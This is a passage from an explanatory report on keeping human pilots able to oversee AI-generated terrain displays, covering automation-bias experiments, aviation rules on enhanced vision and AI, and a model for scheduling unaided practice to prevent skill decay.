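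A more drastic measure is to remove the picture briefly. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried this with 23 French defence staff who drove a real ground robot by video. While each person tried to read a message on a target, the experimenters triggered a low-battery failure, and the robot began to drive itself home. A battery icon turned orange, a mode label flashed twice and the mission status changed. Eight of the 12 people in the control group noticed none of this and kept steering the robot back to the target.

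For the other 11 participants, the screen also hid the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then restored the video with the explanation on top. All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot go home. If the treatment had made no difference, the chance that all eight people who missed the failure would be in the control group would be about one in a thousand.

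The experiment doesn't show whether the video had to be removed or whether a message in the middle of the screen would have been enough. The robot also stopped during the interruption, which an aeroplane can't do. An aircraft on approach would travel about 280 metres in four seconds without a picture. Interrupting the video therefore suits vehicles that can stop, or a secondary screen, better than a pilot's only view of the ground.

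### Does more information make the work harder?

In some emergencies, pilots already get more alerts than they can use. In November 2010, an engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380 after take-off from Singapore. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent over 90 minutes responding to alerts, often repeating the same actions, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the list of alerts aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely. Uncertainty marks and mismatch warnings could add to such overload.

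In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining automation adds to workload. The experiment came from the same US Army laboratory as Ranes and colleagues' study of 17 aviators. Twenty-four aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once on a desktop computer, without a view of terrain. Software could take over any of the tasks, and the researchers set it to score about 80% on most of them.

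Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. In the two "transparent" conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the levels at which the software would offer or withdraw help. In the two "opaque" conditions, they saw only the switches. When handover was voluntary, a coloured switch marked a suggested change and the aviator decided whether to make it. When it was forced, the software took over and returned jobs automatically.

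| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the task (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Efficiency at doing several jobs at once | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
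| Looking time on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default. Their combined analysis of ten workload measures found a significant effect of the panel and no overall effect of the handover method. But aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel, and neither their heart activity nor their pupil size changed significantly.

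The conclusion that transparency makes the work harder depends mainly on two performance measures, multitasking efficiency and watching for warning lights. Aviators did better on both with the panel. The researchers had reversed these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they may have forgotten this when they interpreted the results. They also write that aviators anticipated events better without the panel, although the averages show the opposite. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment is poor evidence for the conclusion.

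Voluntary handover has clearer support. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the changes themselves (an average of 0.84, against 0.64 with forced handover). However, one sample question asked which jobs the software had taken over, and that is easier to answer for someone who pressed the switch. With voluntary handover, aviators were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the displays, and their ratings of their own awareness did not change significantly.

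Neither the panel nor the handover method significantly changed aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire. Vogl and colleagues still conclude that voluntary handover improved trust. They based this largely on aviators looking less at the fuel job while the software did it, but looking less could also be a sign of complacency, since the software scores only 80%.

The panel displayed the reason the software took over or returned a job. It did not show whether the software was doing the job correctly, so the experiment did not test displays that mark doubtful terrain. Vogl and colleagues also apply their advice to flying in poor visibility, where opaque displays would hide the limits that a pilot using a generated view needs to know.

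One proposal is to give explanations on request, which would reduce clutter, but complacent pilots are unlikely to ask because they don't suspect that anything is wrong. Designers could instead keep a few marks on the display that pilots can take in without reading, such as hatching over guessed ground, and save warnings for errors that require action. A pilot in a dust cloud needs to know that the ground shown under the left wheel is a guess, but can wait until after the flight to learn why the model's output was uncertain.

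### Practising with failures

Letting people see a system fail may be more effective than telling them that it can. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process-control task. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Afterwards, the people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. They still did not check everything, and the training did not fully prevent people from following wrong advice.

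The benefit also seems to depend on which failures people practise. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported a related experiment in which training with missed alarms helped people notice later missed alarms but did little to stop them from accepting wrong diagnoses. A pilot who has practised with a runway drawn in the wrong place may therefore be no better at noticing a missing mast. Simulator training for generated views would have to include both kinds of error, as well as a smooth surface drawn over a ditch.

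Teaching people about automation bias without giving them practice has had mixed results. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A year later, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tried similar teaching with professional aircrews, along with on-screen prompts to verify the automation, and found no effect from either.

Training crews to handle display failures takes simulator time that they could spend on engine fires or other emergencies. It can also make failures seem more common than they are. Trainees who see an error on every other landing may learn to distrust a display that is nearly always right, so trainers have to tell them how rare failures are and include many landings where nothing goes wrong.

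### Giving someone the window

Adding a second crew member does not necessarily provide a check on a pilot who doesn't look outside. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Mosier and colleagues found the same with professional crews. Two people watching the same screen can both accept a wrong picture, and each may assume that the other is checking it.

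Many pilots have developed their own ways of checking the automation. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Many described saying mode changes aloud, pointing at the display, or asking the other pilot to confirm an entry. One pilot treated the automation like a bad co-pilot whenever it changed mode. Another wrote that some colleagues cross-checked very well and others not at all. The survey records what pilots said they did, so it can't show whether these habits catch more errors.

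Some airlines use a stricter division of work called a monitored approach, in which one pilot flies on instruments while the other looks for the runway and takes over to land. A similar rule for generated views could require one pilot to look outside and not use the terrain picture below a certain height. The rule also has to specify what that pilot should look for. In NASA's baggage-cart trial, second pilots who were looking for runway lights usually missed the cart. A pilot who had to call "runway clear" rather than "lights in sight" would need to look at the runway surface.

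A pilot who looks outside can't watch the airspeed at the same time. In a small helicopter or a snowplough, there may be nobody else to look outside. In a larger helicopter, a crew member at the side door can call out height and drift during a dusty landing without relying on the display.

### What the rules require

Regulations determine when a pilot may rely on enhanced vision instead of the naked eye. The FAA's *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* (2016) allowed pilots to substitute the sensor image for natural vision all the way to the runway on certain straight-in approaches. Until then, they could substitute it only down to 100 feet above the touchdown zone.

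Many operations still have the 100-foot limit. CFI Notebook's *Enhanced Flight Vision System* explains that below this height, pilots must be able to identify the required visual references with natural vision, while continuing to use the sensor image to confirm that visibility is good enough. This gives them a brief chance to check the image against the view outside. At 100 feet, an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second on a normal three-degree descent is only about eight seconds from the ground, and pilots with a head-up display in the 1980 experiment took just over four seconds to respond to an obstacle.

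Landing entirely on the sensor image removes this check, so its safety depends more on equipment and training. If the aircraft needs two pilots, the US regulation requires a screen that shows the second pilot the sensor image without symbols obscuring the runway. The pilot using a head-up display must be able to turn the image off at once without letting go of the controls. The FAA's *Enhanced Flight Vision System Operations* (2022) sets out the training, checks and recent experience that pilots need. Synthetic vision still only supplements natural vision, however realistic it looks.

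Guidance on AI is less settled. The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends treating AI as a tool rather than a person, and distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and sets no limit on how far pilots may rely on a generated view.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in an ICAO document, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. The act applies to aircraft mainly through separate aviation rules, which are still being prepared. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the act. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

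The second issue of EASA's AI guidance, from March 2024, is the latest completed version. EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. For the more advanced systems, it asks developers to match explanations to the situation, because a long explanation can take too much attention when time is short. It also wants users to learn about unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and to be trained in what to do when the system's confidence is low. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest levels of safety criticality.

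EASA's lowest category, "human augmentation", includes an AI system that detects other aircraft and indicates them to the pilot. EASA expects such a system to have no effect on how pilots work and sees no need for human-factors guidance beyond the existing rules for cockpit design. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the experiments on cues, in which marks changed how people searched and led them to accept wrong targets.

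In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The developer of a display that marks other aircraft could test this in a simulator by leaving some aircraft unmarked and counting how many the pilots miss.

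## How much unaided practice keeps a skill?

A human can realistically take over when the AI-generated view fails only if they can still do the job without it. Keeping that skill requires practice, which takes flying time and money, so an operator needs a way to work out how much is enough. Gan and Gan propose one for organisations whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker, as software reviewers do. A pilot who looks for wires with the help of a detector is in much the same position.

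### The accounting

The model treats skill as a stock that shrinks unless someone adds to it:

skill next period = (share that survives × skill now) + new practice that has taken effect

"Skill" here means the ability to do one particular task with the aid switched off. To keep a skill at the same level, practice in each period, which can be a week or a month, has to replace what fades in that period. For example, a pilot who loses 10% of a skill each month needs enough practice each month to regain that 10%.

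An emergency is harder to handle because new training takes time to work. Suppose a helicopter company finds a software fault in its terrain display and withdraws the display overnight. Its pilots must now read the ground by eye to a required standard, which we set at 1. They lose 10% of this skill each month, and training that starts today has no effect until month 4.

| Month | Pilots who start at 1 | Pilots who start at 1.372 |
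|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Pilots who only just meet the standard on the first day fall below it a month later. To still meet it in month 3, they must start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the standard. The exponent is 3 because the skill fades three times between month 0 and month 3, and by month 4 the new training has begun to help. In general, if a share *q* of the skill remains after each period and training takes *L* periods to take effect, the starting level must be the standard divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1.

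The required starting level depends heavily on the rate of loss. At 20% a month, pilots would have to start at 1.95. Training already under way lowers the required level. If an earlier course adds 0.2 in month 1, a start of about 1.15 is enough.

Gan and Gan chose the 10% and the four periods only to show the arithmetic. The calculation assumes that nobody regains skill during the wait, but pilots without a display would get some practice just by flying. It also treats a lapsed expert and a half-trained beginner as equals if they have the same score, although the expert will usually relearn faster.

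### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan then ask how much practice an organisation would choose to pay for. In their illustration, the organisation minimises the cost of practice and training plus the harm from uncaught errors. They compare three checkers that supply different amounts of information, each of which works for a long time and then fails.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
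|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would catch 12.6%, so the staff with the best checker are not much better than beginners when it fails. They regain most of their lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding it at once.

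The reason is that a good checker leaves human skill little to add. The model measures detection with an index from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of false alarms)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The squared *d′* values of independent sources of evidence add together, so the model measures skill in units of *d′* squared. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first unit of human skill raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from about 99.1% to 99.4% with the strongest. The unit costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strongest checker pays for much less skill.

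That choice is defensible because, over a long run of working and broken periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. A company that wants the fewest errors overall should choose the better checker, but should not promise that its staff can manage without it.

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of pilots. Gan and Gan assume that 15% of skill fades each period, that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, and that errors are equally common whether or not it works. They also assume that practice adds to skill only from the next period, and that the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. If it bore only 30%, its staff with the intermediate checker would catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. The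 result also depends on the checker partly substituting for skill. An organisation with a tool that makes experts more useful might keep more practice.

For terrain views, the biggest gap is that the failure in the model is one that everybody recognises, so the model describes a blank screen better than a picture with a mast missing. (Regular unaided tests could still show whether pilots would be able to find the mast if they looked.)

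In the model, staff can also catch more errors in the first days of a failure by accepting more false alarms, which takes no new skill. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, those with the best checker immediately catch 50.6% of errors, up from 21.5%. Similarly, a helicopter company could tell pilots without a display to turn away from any landing site that looks doubtful. They would reject more good sites, which would be a smaller problem for a sightseeing company than for an air ambulance.

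### What the rules require

Regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice for some jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires a US airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The Code's *Operators' Licenses* requires much more practice from reactor operators.

| | US airline pilots | US power-reactor operators |
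|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter |
| Does a simulator count? | Yes, if it is an approved full flight simulator | Not towards the shifts, but it can for practising abnormal events |
| Return after a lapse | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted height | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant |

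Operators must also pass an operating test every year. The standard programme has them practise some events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. It includes changing the reactor's power by at least 10% with the control rods under manual control. A plant can use its own programme instead if the regulator approves it.

Airline pilots get more practice than the table shows, because they also have regular simulator training and checks. But the 90-day rule alone guarantees very little. It doesn't specify which displays can be on, and its wording doesn't require the pilot to be the only person handling the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* does require this of charter captains who carry passengers. Relief pilots on long flights have always regained their landing currency in simulators, according to FLYING's *Do airline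 crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, and many domestic pilots did so during the pandemic.

There is also little reason to think that the three landings in the US rule are enough to keep a pilot accurate. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment averaged about two landings a month, twice the rule's rate, but long-haul crews still flew less accurately than short-haul crews.

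Hours on shift don't measure practice either, because a reactor operator could spend seven quiet shifts watching automatic systems work. The annual test and the list of abnormal events cover what the shifts may not, so a combination of all three is a better model for terrain views than a count of hours.

### Advice without a count

US advice on manual flying goes further than the 90-day rule, but airlines don't have to follow it. The advice began with *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert the FAA issued after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when workload was low.

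Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General followed up with an audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. It drew on interviews with managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* reports that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did. PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* adds that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, the skill pilots need most while the automation is on.

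The second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), urged airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps whole flights, sometimes with the flight director off. It left the decision to the captain, who should weigh the weather, terrain, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

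The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer advisory circular, repeats most of this. It warns airlines that requiring automation too often may weaken manual skills, and says pilots need to practise in both the aircraft and the simulator. Neither the circular nor the two alerts are binding. The FAA lists the circular as active, and its *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* still includes both alerts.

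The objection to quotas is reasonable, because a pilot who is short of hours near the end of the month might fly by hand on a bad day. But an airline can't produce evidence for a quota without recording how much its pilots practise and testing what they can do. The FAA planned a survey about the 2017 alert. *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) provided for 972 responses and asked airlines and charter companies how they had built the alert's advice into their training and operations. The answers would show which policies had changed, but not how many hours pilots flew by hand or whether they flew any better.

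### An unaided session

The FAA suggests that pilots practise with various combinations of the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle switched off, but its advice leaves the terrain picture on. A pilot could follow it and never practise reading the ground unaided. For a helicopter pilot who normally uses a synthetic view with marked obstacles, a useful session might be an hour with that view off, in clear air, over an unfamiliar route.

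The pilot would first plan the route on a paper map and fly it with the moving map and terrain picture off, pointing out the aircraft's position every few minutes. At a landing site the company has already surveyed, the pilot would circle and say aloud how steep the ground is, which way it slopes, and where there might be wires. The pilot would switch the display on only after making these judgments, and then compare them with what it shows.

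The order matters because a pilot who saw the display first would be checking its answer instead of forming one. Comparing the two answers afterwards provides the feedback that makes the flight useful as practice, and occasionally shows the pilot a fault in the display, such as a pole it failed to mark. The survey should settle disagreements, because otherwise the pilot might learn the display's mistakes.

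A practice session should run from planning to landing. The FAA similarly says of visual approaches that a pilot who takes over only for the last few kilometres, with the aircraft already set up to land, shows some control but little of the planning and judgement that come before. In some sessions, the aids should also be switched off one at a time, so that an instructor can see whether the pilot struggles without the map or without the obstacle marks.

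Practice in clear air, however well planned, doesn't fully prepare operators for a failure of the AI-generated view. Learned models are weakest in unusual conditions such as dust or low winter sun, and a pilot who is good at spotting wires at noon may not be good at it in those conditions. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the kinds of cases they would face in a failure. Driving on a dry road with the lane display off would barely prepare a snowplough operator for a white-out, so the practice would have to take place on a closed track or in a simulator.

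### How many sessions, and how to tell

With a measured rate of loss, the accounting could turn a safety target into a number of sessions. Suppose a company wants its pilots to report 90% of wires, with false reports in 5% of scenes that have none. In the model's units, that takes a skill of about 8.3 beyond what an untrained person has. If pilots lose 5% a month and each session adds 0.2, they need about two sessions a month to stay level. If the company also wants them to remain above the target for the three months that retraining would take to count, they must hold about 9.2, which takes 2.3 sessions a month. The reserve therefore adds little to the cost of practice. (The 5% and the 0.2 are invented, because no one seems to have measured either for reading terrain.)

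The company could estimate both by testing pilots repeatedly and logging what they practise between tests. Gan and Gan would compare each score with the previous one and with the practice since. The abstract of Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* describes mathematical models of skill loss and a programme of regular manual flying. An airline would need the same measurements before it could base a schedule on such models.

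A short test would not measure a pilot's skill loss accurately enough. On the figures above, a pilot who stopped practising would go from finding 90% of wires to about 89% after a month and 70% after a year. A test with 100 wire scenes and 100 empty ones could not detect the one-month drop. It could only just distinguish the one-year drop in one pilot's *d′* from chance, because 100 empty scenes give a poor estimate of a 5% false-alarm rate. With 400 empty scenes, the one-year drop would be clear. At ten seconds a scene, the resulting 500-scene test would take nearly an hour and a half, which is manageable once a year with video clips. A company that wanted quicker answers could pool all its pilots' results to learn whether the training programme works, but it would not learn which pilot needs help.

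Video clips work well for testing how pilots search for wires, because the testers know where every wire is and can add more. They can't test whether a pilot can slow to a hover over a chosen spot, because the pilot has to control the movement to do that.

### Simulator or aircraft

Simulators can show dust, wires and display failures without putting anyone at risk. They seem well suited to practising decisions after a failure, such as whether to climb away or continue. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

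But a pilot who switches off the synthetic view in a simulator still sees computer-drawn terrain. It may have the same smooth hills and repeated textures, and lack the bushes and moving grass that help pilots judge height. Caution is warranted because the landing students' best simulator training turned out worse in the aircraft.

The nuclear rules deal with this by requiring plants to test their simulators and correct any differences from the real control room. A helicopter company could similarly have a few pilots judge the same slopes and heights in the simulator and in the air. If their errors matched, pilots could do more of their practice in the simulator; otherwise, they would need to practise those judgements in the air.

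### The risk of practising on real flights

Pilots lose some protection whenever they fly without the display, so practice can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the display fails on one flight in 10,000, and a failure leads to a crash one time in 50 for pilots who never practise and one time in 200 for those who do. Practice then prevents 1.5 crashes per million flights. If pilots practise on one flight in ten, it is worthwhile only if switching off the display adds fewer than 15 crashes per million practice flights.

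The added risk could well be lower than that in clear air over familiar country with a second pilot watching, and could easily be higher at night among mountains. The calculation also understates the benefit of practice, because it ignores the times when a skilled pilot notices an error on a display that is still working.

The company can reduce the risk of unaided practice without making it less useful. In a two-pilot helicopter, one pilot can fly unaided while the other keeps the terrain picture on and speaks up if the aircraft comes within an agreed distance of an obstacle. Terrain warnings should stay on for both. Flights without passengers, such as those returning an empty helicopter to base, are the obvious place to start, though a company with few of them would have to pay for extra flights.

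Leaving the choice entirely to each captain is risky because the pilots who most need practice may be the least willing to switch the display off. A workable compromise would be to require a minimum number of sessions per quarter but let the captain choose the days and stop a session at any time. Gan and Gan suggest also adopting the reactor rules' regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the standard. A pilot who missed the minimum because of a month of fog would then fly the next few sessions with an instructor instead of making up the hours in bad weather.
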